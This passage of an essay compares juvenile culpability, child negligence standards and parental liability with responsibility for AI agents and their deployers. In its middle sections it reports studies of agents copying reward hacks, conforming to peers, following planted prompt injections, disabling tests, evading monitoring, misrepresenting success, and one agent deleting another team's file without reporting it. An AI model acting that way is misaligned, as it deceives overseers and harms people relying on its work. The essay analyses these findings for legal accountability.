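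In *Montgomery v. Louisiana* (2016), the Court made *Miller* apply to people already in prison, including Henry Montgomery, who had killed a deputy sheriff in 1963 at seventeen. Kennedy also read *Miller* as reserving life without parole for the rare juvenile whose crime reflects "permanent incorrigibility". Scalia objected that this rewrote *Miller*, which had only specified what judges must consider. A more conservative Court largely adopted his view in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), which concerned a fifteen-year-old who had stabbed his grandfather to death. It held, six to three, that a judge need not find a young murderer incorrigible before sentencing him to life without parole, as long as the judge was free to choose a lesser sentence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that this gutted the two earlier rulings, because judges could now impose the sentence on juveniles whose crimes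 reflected ordinary immaturity.

Sotomayor was right that *Jones* weakened the protection. But the *Montgomery* standard depended on judges identifying the juveniles who would never change, and Steinberg and Scott had argued that nobody could do this reliably.

State courts have since disagreed about people just over eighteen. Sheldon Mattis was eighteen when he gave a gun to a seventeen-year-old friend, who killed one boy with it and wounded another. The friend could seek parole after fifteen years, but Mattis was sentenced to life without parole. In *Commonwealth v. Mattis* (2024), the highest court of Massachusetts ruled by four to three that its state constitution forbids that sentence for crimes committed before the age of twenty-one. In *People v. Taylor* (2025), Michigan's Supreme Court barred only automatic life without parole for offenders aged nineteen and twenty, as it had for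 eighteen-year-olds in 2022. Judges there may still impose the sentence after considering the offender's youth. In *People v. Hardin* (2024), California's highest court upheld a law that gives special parole hearings to many people who offended before twenty-six but denies them to those serving life without parole for crimes committed at eighteen or older.

### Measuring maturity

When Steinberg and Scott wrote their article, much of the research on peer pressure had asked teenagers what they would do in imaginary situations. They admitted that few studies had compared adolescents and adults under real pressure. Margo Gardner and Steinberg tried to fill part of this gap in *Peer Influence on Risk Taking* (2005). They recruited 306 people in three age groups (13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 or older) to play a driving game. Players earned more by letting the car go on after a traffic light turned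 yellow, but lost their winnings if it crashed. They were randomly assigned to play alone or with two others of their own age, who could watch and give advice. According to Steinberg's later summary, having peers present roughly doubled the risks that the youngest group took and raised those of the middle group by about half, but had little effect on the oldest group.

Random assignment makes it likely that the presence of friends caused the difference. But crashing a car on a screen has trivial consequences compared with being arrested, and a taste for risk in a game may not predict robbery. The experiment is better evidence that adolescents act differently in front of their friends than it is for any claim about how much less punishment they deserve.

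For *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged ten to thirty in eleven countries, including China, Kenya, Jordan, Sweden and the United States. On average, performance on tests of basic mental abilities reached adult levels at around sixteen, but psychosocial maturity did so only after eighteen. Because they tested each person only once, some of the gap could reflect differences between generations, though its appearance across such different countries makes that less likely.

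These results offer a reply to Scalia's point about abortion. A sixteen-year-old who has days to think and adults to consult relies mainly on reasoning, which is nearly mature by then, while a boy whose friends suggest a robbery relies on restraint, which matures later. So both of the psychologists' positions can be right. The results also make a fixed line at eighteen harder to defend, and courts like the one in Massachusetts have used similar research to move it.

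### What averages can show

This evidence doesn't answer O'Connor's objection. Whatever the average for seventeen-year-olds, some of them may be more mature than many adults, and a court punishes one person at a time. The legal scholar Terry Maroney found in *The False Promise of Adolescent Brain Science in Juvenile Justice* (2009) that judges often gave brain research little weight in individual cases, partly because a finding about a group is weak evidence about any one member. Stephen Morse, another legal scholar, thought brain scans added almost nothing to the Supreme Court cases. He argued that if adolescents behave less rationally than adults, their behaviour is the evidence that matters to the law.

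Steinberg and Scott agreed that punishing an unusually mature youth as an adult might be fair if courts could identify him with some certainty, but they did not believe courts could. Without a reliable test, a gruesome crime or a childish face would sway judges and juries, and research suggested that they were more likely to overlook immaturity in defendants from racial minorities. A general rule avoids those mistakes, though it is too lenient with a few.

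This is a strong argument for a rule about executions, which no court can undo. It proves less about culpability, because it shows only that courts cannot tell which seventeen-year-olds deserve full blame, and some of them may.

Some of this difficulty goes away with AI agents. Copies of the same model start with identical trained values, so results from a thousand runs are more direct evidence about the model a deployer is using than research on a thousand teenagers is about Christopher Simmons. But the same model can behave very differently in different settings, so results from one may not carry over to another.

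### AI agents under pressure

Of the three reasons for blaming adolescents less, openness to pressure has the clearest counterpart in AI agents. One form is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Newer models have since replaced most of those, but sycophancy is common enough that independent testers still measure it.

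Conformity can be compared more directly between agents and people. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. The participants gave the group's answer about 32 percent of the time. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a version of this experiment with twelve models and seven simulated peers, on questions ranging from line lengths to logic puzzles. The models switched from their own answer to the group's wrong one in 13.3 percent of trials. The figure rose to 16.7 percent when the peers were described as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when they were described as members of another. The pattern held even when the groups differed only in their labels, blue and green.

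The models conformed less on this test than Asch's subjects, who were adults, so the result is poor evidence that AI agents are like adolescents. However, a single dissenter who gave the right answer cut conformity among Asch's subjects to about 5.5 percent, whereas a dissenter from the majority's own group made almost no difference to the models.

Agents with a task to complete can yield to peer influence much more often. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems and ran their code through tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. In the main experiments, which used one OpenAI model, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. That rose to 94 percent when agents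 could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

Vaid gives two explanations for the jump. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and it also shows the agent a method that works. Steinberg and Scott similarly described peers both as people whose approval a teenager wants and as models of how to get something. Agents copied a cheat less when only its label was changed from accepted to rejected, which suggests that permission matters. Yet after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated. Those agents had seen a method but hardly any sign of approval, which suggests that the method matters too.

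Some of this pressure came from what agents were told about the system, not from peers. When Vaid told some agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Teenagers mostly choose their own friends, whereas the deployer chooses an agent's teammates, what it can see of their work and what counts as success. The deployer can also reduce the pressure with little effort. When teammates' work carried no labels, a single message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. A warning helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat.

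Agents should still consider what other agents tell them, because a model that never yields to its peers also never accepts a correction from them (*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, 2026). Teenagers, too, learn a good deal from the people who influence them.

Agents may also obey strangers. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read while working, and the agent may treat them as part of its assignment. Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests the safety of AI systems, ran a month-long public contest with a British government institute in which people tried by various means to make agents do harmful things. They succeeded about 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. This is about one success in 29 attempts, and a determined attacker can try many times. An agent that follows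 planted instructions is more like someone who was tricked than someone who gave in to friends. If the attacker meant to commit a crime, the rule of innocent agency may well make the attacker guilty of it.

Even if pressure changes what an agent does, it may not reduce the agent's blame. Steinberg and Scott asked how an ordinary adolescent would have responded, which works as a standard because adolescents are broadly alike. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a deployer whose agents cheated could not say that any agent would have done the same. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Because there is no ordinary agent to use as a standard, it makes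 more sense to ask who put this model under this pressure and whether they could have known how it would respond.

### Do AI agents act on impulse?

The parallel with teenage impulsiveness is weaker. The closest match is an agent that states a rule and then breaks it, which looks a little like Icenogle's finding that reasoning matures before restraint. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own breaches as acceptable exceptions. Agents also break rules they have stated in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents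 and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent, and of misrepresenting success in about another 2 percent. Some of the agents involved had written that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

The boy in Steinberg and Scott's example was excited and had no time to think. These agents had often written out their reasoning before they acted, and no one has shown that they were in a state like excitement. An agent that notes a rule and then makes an exception for itself is more like an accountant who talks himself into a small fraud, and the law does not usually blame the accountant less for having thought it over.

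Users do complain about something like haste in AI agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, classifies 43.4 percent of the reports as "overeagerness". But the incidents are unverified, an AI system assigned the categories, and people post about agents that annoyed them, so the figure is weak evidence of how agents usually behave.

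Two experiments suggest that more thought or clearer rules can help. When Soffer and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, conformity to a wrong majority fell by half, from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. This is some evidence for a parallel with impulsiveness, since people advise teenagers to think first. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models cybersecurity exercises under increasingly strict instructions. When the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating dropped from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. This suggests many models had been exploiting loose instructions, which the people who write them can tighten. But the stricter wording increased cheating in four models, so a deployer would have to test it on the particular model.

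### Unformed character or a developer's choices?

The argument from character works only if the bad conduct belongs to a stage that most people outgrow. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a rough check of whether AI agents have such a stage. Its cheating test measures how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

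| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Teenagers differ a great deal from one another, so a wide spread in AI models' results does not by itself rule out a common stage of growth. But the differences would have to follow a shared path. Icenogle and colleagues found the same general order of development in people who grew up in very different countries. Among AI models, results depend heavily on which company made the model. According to Faisal, the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

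Newer models show signs of improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0 to 19.5 percent, cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each newer model is a separate product, made by a developer who changed something. A teenager becomes less reckless partly just by getting older, but a released model whose trained values stay fixed will cheat as often next year as it does now, given the same tasks and settings. Whether retraining a model amounts to changing its character is a further question.

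Results on other tests also suggest that AI agents don't fall on a single scale of maturity. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting planted instructions but did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on tests of cheating. If some agents were just more mature than others, the same ones should do well on both. The results fit better with the idea that developers worked on different problems, or had more success with some than with others.

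Differences in capability may explain part of the spread. A model that can finish a task honestly has less reason to cheat than one that gets stuck. Google's Flash models are built to be fast and cheap, so comparing one with OpenAI's best model mixes the effects of capability and training. Capability could also bias the figures the other way, since a more capable model might cheat in ways that testers miss. The best check would be to compare equally capable models with different training. Chance also matters, mainly near the top of the table. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its rank among the models closest to it is uncertain, but chance could not plausibly explain the gap between it and Grok 4.7.

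Steinberg and Scott would blame a teenager less than an adult because his crime probably does not reflect the adult he will become. This reason is hard to apply to an AI agent. If a model cheats in half of its runs, cheating is a fairly settled trait of that model. In this respect it resembles an impulsive thirty-year-old, whose blame Steinberg and Scott would not reduce.

Even if an AI agent were immature, that would do little to excuse its developer. Adolescents do not choose their age, and parents can delay only briefly when their children start going out with friends. A developer, however, decides when to release a model and can measure beforehand how often it cheats, so a high rate is a reason to expect more care from the developer before the release.

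## What happens when a child takes on adult work?

A person who accidentally injures someone may have to pay for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge the person's conduct against a standard of care. For adults, that standard is what a reasonable person would have done, even if the adult is naturally thoughtless. The phrase "reasonable man" dates to an 1837 English case, according to the Washington Supreme Court's *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1979). Courts later made exceptions for physical impairments such as blindness and applied a different standard to children.

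In the Australian case of *McHale v Watson* (1966), a twelve-year-old boy threw a piece of sharpened metal at a wooden post. It glanced off and hit a girl in the eye. Most of the judges compared him with an ordinary boy of twelve, and the girl lost her claim. Justice Kitto thought it unrealistic to expect a boy of that age to consider how hard the wood was or foresee that the metal might bounce. He felt sorry for the girl, but wrote that people must accept certain risks from others, including that "boys of twelve may behave as boys of twelve".

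English judges took the same approach. Casemine's *Mullin v. Richards & Anor* summarises a 1998 appeal about two fifteen-year-old girls who fenced with plastic rulers at school. One ruler snapped, and a fragment left one of the girls without useful sight in one eye. The other girl was not liable, because the game was common at the school and there was no evidence that an ordinary fifteen-year-old would have seen a significant risk in it. In the Court of Appeal's *Orchard v Lee* (2009), a thirteen-year-old boy playing tag ran backwards into a lunchtime supervisor and injured her quite seriously. Lord Justice Waller held that the boy would be liable only if he had played in a way well outside the norm for his age.

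American courts usually look more closely at the particular child, comparing the child with others of the same age, intelligence and experience. In *Donovan v. Sutton* (2021), the Utah Supreme Court found no negligence by a nine-year-old beginner who lost control on an easy ski run and hit a woman who had stopped to take a photograph. The girl had taken a lesson the year before, was skiing slowly beside her father, and shouted a warning.

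Some children are too young for any such comparison. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, treats children under five as incapable of negligence. The Utah Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Nielsen v. Bell* (2016), after a boy aged four years and nine months threw a toy dolphin that blinded his babysitter in one eye. The majority reasoned that children so young have little ability to foresee harm or control impulses, so they rarely deserve criticism and the threat of liability is unlikely to change what they do. About a dozen states instead use seven and fourteen, the ages that Blackstone gave for crime. Justice Lee, dissenting in Utah, complained that judges were relying on outdated psychology. He would have always treated children under three as incapable of negligence, and those from three to seven as incapable unless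 expert evidence showed otherwise.

A six-year-old can therefore be liable for negligence in Utah but is too young to be prosecuted in England. Negligence law and criminal law also test different abilities. A young child may know that an act is wrong but be unable to foresee its consequences, in which case the child has not been negligent, according to the Law Handbook SA.

### Boats and snowmobiles

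The child standard has an important exception, which *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961) helped to establish. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that a child operating a car, plane or powerboat must meet the adult standard. In that case, a twelve-year-old boy drove a motorboat across a fishing line trailing behind a woman's boat, and his propeller wound it in. Her reel broke apart, and a piece went through her glasses and injured her eye. The trial judge told the jury to compare the boy with other children, and the jury found for him, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

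Justice Loevinger noted that most earlier cases involved children who had failed to protect themselves, whereas this boy had endangered someone else. People who see children throwing balls or riding tricycles can expect some carelessness. But they cannot tell whether a child is driving an approaching powerboat, and they usually could not protect themselves even if warned.

In *Robinson v. Lindsay*, thirteen-year-old Billy Anderson had an accident while driving a snowmobile, and an eleven-year-old girl lost the full use of her thumb. The Washington Supreme Court also required an adult standard, but for a different main reason. Some courts had described the exception as covering activities normally for adults only. The Washington judges preferred to ask whether the activity was inherently dangerous, as driving a powerful vehicle is. They thought this would discourage children from driving such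 machines while leaving them free to play.

The reason for the exception mattered because Anderson's side had argued that children of all ages drive snowmobiles. The Washington Court of Appeals had rejected that argument on public policy grounds in *Robinson v. Lindsay* (1978). The argument would be fairly good if the exception depended on who usually does the activity, but snowmobiles don't become safer because many children drive them. Anderson's two years of experience did not entitle him to a lower standard either.

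These reasons also help explain why the child standard still applied to the young skier in Utah. The woman she hit had no time to move, but was standing on a run called "First Time", where she could expect beginners. A nine-year-old on skis is also much less dangerous than a child operating a thirty-horsepower machine.

### AI agents in professional work

The Minnesota court's concern about hidden immaturity applies with some force to an AI agent that checks prescriptions, prepares court documents or manages someone's savings. A patient may not know that an agent approved a dose, and a label saying so would not help the patient check the dose. The concern is weaker when a lawyer reviews a document that an agent drafted, because the lawyer can guard against mistakes, though the client usually cannot.

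The danger is obvious in medicine, where a wrong dose can kill, but less obvious in law and finance. The Washington court had powerful vehicles in mind, and a badly drafted contract is not dangerous in that sense, though someone may lose a house because of it. A draft of an earlier *Restatement*, which the Minnesota judges quoted without adopting, fits legal and financial work better. It would have applied the adult standard to activities that normally only adults undertake and that require adult qualifications. The case for extending the exception to such work therefore depends more on the need for qualifications than on physical danger.

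The deterrent reason is probably stronger for AI agents than for children. Few thirteen-year-olds consider negligence law when choosing whether to ride a snowmobile, but a company can ask its lawyers before deciding whether to let an agent approve prescriptions.

The reasons for leniency also mostly don't apply to agents. Children need to play and explore to grow up, and some accidents will result. An agent can practise on old cases or simulated patients without putting anyone at risk. A developer might reply that simulations leave things out and that agents improve through real work. That would justify letting the agent work while a qualified person checks the results, as a hospital might do with a trainee, but it would not justify giving patients less protection in the meantime.

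An AI agent's immaturity should therefore not reduce the responsibility of the people who put it to work. Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare AI agents with human agents who act on someone else's behalf, and similarly argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not generally reduce anyone's duty of care. Because AI agents lack intentions, Ayres and Balkin would judge both the agents and the people who use them by objective standards. They would apply the strictest standard when an agent does the work of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first.

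The comparison with young drivers does not settle when a deployer should be liable for what an AI agent does. The boy in the motorboat was himself the defendant, but an AI agent cannot pay damages. A court could compare the agent's act with what a competent professional would have done, and make the deployer pay if the act fell short. Or it could ask only whether the deployer chose and checked the agent carefully, much as courts do when an adult lends a boat to an unfit child (negligent entrustment). A careful deployer could be liable under the first approach but not the second.

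### Proposals for a "reasonable AI"

Some legal scholars reject the human professional as the standard. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues that a human benchmark is too low, since AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. But there are often too few AI systems to compare them only with each other. Diamantis would treat an algorithm as negligent if it causes injury at a higher rate than all the people and AI systems doing the same kind of thing, taken together.

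Suppose that human pharmacists let through ten harmful errors in every 10,000 prescriptions, while AI agents on average let through four. The combined rate falls from 9.4 when agents handle a tenth of the work to 4.6 when they handle nine-tenths. Judged against the combined rate, an agent with a rate of six would pass at first and later count as negligent, even though it had not changed.

Diamantis sees this rising standard as an advantage because it requires more of AI as the technology improves. The proposal is also meant to encourage companies to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others. The pharmacy figures suggest that it would not always do so. Once the benchmark has fallen to 4.6, the company would face liability for using the agent whose rate is six, even though replacing a typical pharmacist with that agent would prevent four errors in every 10,000 prescriptions.

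An average is also an odd measure of care. An article in Lawfare describes the modern reasonableness standard as a move away from defining due care merely as what people usually do. If every pharmacy skipped an easy safety check, the combined rate would include the resulting injuries, so a pharmacy that skipped it could still pass.

Kolt starts from the American law on people who act for others, which requires the care normal for agents in similar circumstances and takes account of any special skills. Applied to AI, this suggests that an agent built for medicine should meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same medical work. But Kolt warns that large developers might avoid building specialised agents to escape the higher standard, and that companies with less money might then build them less safely.

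The Minnesota ruling suggests a way to reduce this problem. It tied the standard to the activity, so an inexperienced child had to be as careful as any other boat operator. If general-purpose agents had to meet the professional standard whenever they did professional work, a developer would gain much less by avoiding specialisation. Courts could still expect more of a specialised agent, but the difference would be smaller.

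In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that much of the existing law does not require a court to trace how an AI system reached its result. Under an objective test, the court asks whether the defendant acted reasonably, whatever happened inside the machine. They would apply negligence in some settings and stricter rules or product liability in others.

### A wrong dose

An AI agent may do better than professionals at most of a job and still make mistakes that no professional would. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) attributes much of AI's strength to its use of statistical patterns, which need not follow the conceptual links that people rely on. Using these patterns could plausibly lead to unusual mistakes as well.

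Imagine a pharmacy uses an agent that lets through only four harmful errors in 10,000 prescriptions, compared with ten for human pharmacists. It is especially good at spotting dangerous drug combinations. It receives a prescription for a four-year-old whose weight is listed as "40" with no unit. The doctor meant pounds, but the agent assumes kilograms and approves more than twice the right dose, and the child becomes seriously ill. A trainee in her first week would have noticed that 40 kilograms is far too heavy for a four-year-old.

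The table assumes that agents still do a tenth of the work, so the combined rate of error is 9.4.

| Approach | What the court would compare | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Child standard, applied to AI | The agent with others of similar ability and experience | Not negligent if they would make the same mistake |
| Adult-activity exception | The agent's act with that of a competent pharmacist | Negligent |
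| Diamantis | The agent's rate of harm with the combined rate | Not negligent, at 4 against 9.4 |
| Kolt | The agent with others in similar circumstances, allowing for special skills | Probably negligent if built for pharmacy, less clear if general-purpose |
| Abraham and Sharkey's objective test | The pharmacy's conduct with that of a reasonable pharmacy | Depends on its testing and checks |

The child standard works badly for AI agents because an agent's closest peers are copies of the same model. They would probably make the same mistake, so comparing the agent with them would excuse mistakes caused by a flaw in the model. Comparing a twelve-year-old boy with ordinary children his age is more useful because he may have been much more careless than most of them.

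The result under Diamantis's proposal depends on what counts as the same kind of activity. Suppose the agent misses thirty harmful errors in every 10,000 prescriptions for children, and pharmacists miss ten. It would pass if judged on all prescriptions but fail on children's prescriptions alone. Lawyers for each side would argue for the category that suited them, and they would have many to choose from if the agent's abilities were uneven.

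The adult standard still applies to a pharmacy that has cut its errors by more than half, just as a driver with a perfect record still has to pay for the one accident he carelessly causes. This may seem harsh, but if the pharmacy must pay for every harmful error, whether a person or an agent makes it, switching to the agent still saves it money because it pays for four errors instead of ten.

However, courts do not make pharmacies pay for every error. A careful pharmacist would have avoided perhaps only three of the ten human errors. If all four of the agent's errors were obvious, the pharmacy would pay for four errors instead of three, even though its customers were safer. Diamantis's proposal avoids this result, but does so by denying the child's family any damages for negligence.

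The pharmacy might also argue that nobody could have foreseen such a strange mistake. Abungu (2026) expects developers and operators of AI agents to make this argument. It would have limited force in Minnesota, where the Supreme Court explained in the motorboat case that foresight matters in deciding whether someone was careless, but that a careless person is liable for the harm that follows even if he could not have foreseen that particular injury. English law does require the kind of injury to be foreseeable. An overdose is foreseeable when software approves doses, so the pharmacy's argument would probably fail in England too.

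The pharmacy would have a better argument if it had been careful. A simple, inexpensive program that compares a patient's weight with their age would have caught this error. A pharmacy without one looks careless, and a court could say so without knowing why the agent misread the number. But suppose the pharmacy had installed that program and tested the agent widely on children's prescriptions, and the agent then made some other bizarre mistake. The pharmacy might pass an objective test of its own conduct, but it would still have to pay under the adult standard, because no competent pharmacist would have approved the dose. The reasons in the motorboat case favour making it pay, since the child's parents could not see the agent's weakness or guard against it, and the pharmacy chose to rely on the agent.

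## When do parents answer for what a child does?

Few children have any money, so the people they harm usually want the parents to pay. Whether the parents have to pay depends a good deal on where they live. In England and most of the United States, parents are generally liable only if they were careless, though American parents can also be liable for some harm their child causes deliberately. In France, parents are liable even if they were careful. German and Dutch law falls between the two.

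### Careless parents

Judge Ellington (2014), in *Boston et al. v. Athearn et al.*, set out Georgia's rule, which is typical of American states. Parents are not liable for a child's wrong merely because they are the parents, but they are liable for negligent supervision, which means failing to take reasonable care to control someone in their charge.

The usual statement of this duty is section 316 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the edition before the one Utah's judges followed. It requires parents to take reasonable care to stop a child from intentionally harming others or creating an unreasonable risk of bodily harm. The duty applies only if parents have reason to know they can control the child, and know or should know that control is needed and that they have the opportunity to exercise it. Most disputes are about whether the parents should have known that control was needed.

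Parents can also be liable for negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone they know, or should know, is unfit to use it. *Rachel Dodson, et al. v. Richard Paul Kleffman and Hunter Scott Kleffman*, a Virginia appeal reproduced on FindLaw, concerns a fifteen-year-old boy who had held a learner's permit for 38 days. He drove the family pickup into a junction without braking for the stop sign, and the collision killed another driver. His mother was in the front, with a younger brother between her and the boy, and his stepfather was in the back.

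The Virginia judges rejected the claim of negligent entrustment because the boy's inexperience, which all new drivers share, did not make him unfit to drive. They contrasted him with a man in an earlier case whose eye disorder disqualified him from holding a licence, and whose friend knew this and lent him a car anyway. But they let a negligence claim against the mother go forward, because she had allegedly undertaken to supervise the drive and then paid no attention. Otherwise, they pointed out, a supervising adult could sleep through the drive without being liable. Undertaking to supervise did not make her liable for every mistake her son made. The claim against the stepfather failed.

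### When American parents pay without fault

Nearly every American state has a statute that makes parents pay for some of the damage their children do on purpose, even if the parents were careful. This is vicarious liability, which means being liable for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to them. The sums are usually small. Georgia limits them to $10,000 plus court costs, and Michigan to $2,500. California initially set its limit at $25,000 and adjusts it for the cost of living. Hawaii and Louisiana have no limit.

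Georgia's legislators wrote in the statute that it was meant to help control juvenile delinquency, not to compensate victims. That helps explain the limit on what parents owe, since a sum intended to warn parents need not match the damage. In 1971, the state's highest court had struck down an earlier version that had no limit.

### France, Germany and the Netherlands

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes parents who hold parental authority jointly liable for damage that their minor children cause. Parents could once avoid liability by proving that they had brought up and supervised the child properly. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, ended that defence in 1997, in a case about a twelve-year-old cyclist who collided with a motorcyclist. Since then parents have had only two defences, force majeure (an outside event that nobody could have foreseen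 or resisted) and the victim's own fault. In 2002 the court added that parents are liable even if the child did nothing wrong, as long as the child's act directly caused the damage.

The article used to cover only children who lived with their parents, and courts read this to exclude a divorced parent whose child lived mainly with the other. The Cour de cassation reversed this reading in June 2024, in the case of a boy who had set several fires. His parents were divorced and he lived with his mother. The court held that his father, who still shared parental authority, was also liable, and that a parent stops being liable only when an official or a judge places the child in someone else's care. A year later, Parliament removed from the article the requirement that the child live with the parents.

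Holding the father liable lets the victims claim from either parent without having to investigate how the family lived. That is a better justification than his chance to prevent the fires, because he may have been nowhere near them. Insurance makes this liability less harsh, since most French households have liability cover and the French Insurance Code requires the insurer to pay for damage the policyholder's child causes, even on purpose.

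German law presumes that parents are at fault when their child unlawfully causes damage. Under section 832 of the German Civil Code, people with a legal duty to supervise a child must pay for the damage unless they prove that they supervised properly or that it would have happened anyway. The supervision required depends on the child's age and character. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, accepted that parents need not constantly watch a normal child of seven or eight who is playing outside. Courts are stricter about fire, especially if the child has played with it before.

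In Germany, the child may be liable too. Section 828 exempts children under seven, and those under ten for most road accidents. Older children are liable unless they prove that they lacked the insight to recognise their responsibility. If neither the child nor the parents are liable, a court can still make the child pay under section 829 when fairness requires it, for example when the child is rich and the victim is poor. But the court must leave the child enough to live on.

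Under the Dutch Civil Code, liability shifts from parent to child with age. A child under fourteen is not liable, and the parents must pay for any act that would have been a wrong if someone older had done it. At fourteen and fifteen the child is liable, and so are the parents unless they cannot be blamed for failing to stop the child. From sixteen the child is liable alone, unless the parents were themselves negligent.

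### One fire under four systems

Suppose a twelve-year-old boy takes a lighter from a kitchen drawer and, for fun, burns down a neighbour's shed while his parents are at work. The damage is 20,000 dollars or euros. As far as anyone knows, he has never played with fire before. The table shows what the neighbour could claim, and what would change if the boy were fifteen. If more than one person is liable for the whole sum, the neighbour can collect it only once.

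| Place | At 12 | What the parents can plead | At 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Parents owe up to $10,000 plus court costs, or all $20,000 if they were careless. The boy owes nothing | That he did not act wilfully, and that they had no reason to expect a fire | The boy owes $20,000. The parents' position is the same |
| France | Parents and boy each owe €20,000 | Force majeure or the neighbour's own fault | No change |
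| Germany | The boy owes €20,000 unless he lacked insight. So do the parents, unless they disprove fault | That they supervised him properly, or that the fire would have happened anyway | The same rules, but the parents can more easily show that they did enough |
| Netherlands | Parents owe €20,000. The boy owes nothing | Nothing about how well they supervised him | The boy owes €20,000. So do the parents, unless they cannot be blamed for not stopping him |

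The boy owes nothing because he is twelve, and children under thirteen cannot be sued in Georgia. His parents had no warning, so the neighbour would probably get $10,000 from them and bear the other half of the loss, or claim it from an insurer. If the boy had only meant to make a campfire, the statute on wilful damage would not apply, and the neighbour might get nothing. If his mother had found scorched newspapers in the garage a month earlier and done nothing, a jury could make her pay the whole $20,000.

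In Germany the parents would argue that they had taught the boy about fire and that a normal twelve-year-old can spend an afternoon alone. This defence might well succeed, though the lighter in the drawer would weaken it. The boy would find it hard to argue that he lacked insight, since most twelve-year-olds know that they must not burn down a shed. If his argument failed, he would owe €20,000, and he could still be paying it off as an adult because a German judgment stays enforceable for thirty years. If he and his parents were both liable, the Civil Code would let the parents recover from him whatever they had paid.

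The Dutch rules are easy to defend as fair, because the child becomes responsible as the parents lose the power to control him. But once he is sixteen, the neighbour may be left with a claim against a boy with no money. The French rules protect the neighbour whatever the child's age, but they treat parents who ignored a child playing with matches the same as parents who did everything right.

### What did the parents know?

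Under the Georgia rule, whether parents are liable depends largely on notice, meaning what they knew or should have known. In May 2011, thirteen-year-old Dustin Athearn and a friend set up a fake Facebook profile of a classmate, Alex Boston. Athearn used a photograph he had taken of her and altered to make her look fat. They posted sexual and racist remarks in her name, along with false claims that she took illegal drugs. Within a day or two, the profile was connected to more than seventy people, including her teachers and relatives.

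The school found out on May 10, suspended both children from class for two days, and sent a form to their parents. Dustin's mother signed it and discussed it with his father, and they stopped him from seeing his friends after school for a week. They never looked at the profile, asked who had seen it, or told him to delete it. The profile stayed up and kept attracting visitors for another eleven months, until Facebook removed it shortly after Alex's family sued.

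The Athearns argued that they could not have known what Dustin would do until he had done it. Ellington accepted that this might be true of the first posts, but held that their duty to supervise him continued afterward. Each new reader added to the harm, and from May 10 the parents knew enough to act. The court ruled that a jury could find them liable for whatever part of the harm resulted from their inaction, but did not itself find them liable. It rejected a separate claim that they had to remove the profile because it existed on their property. The Athearns controlled Dustin, but they did not control the page because only the person who had opened the account could delete it.

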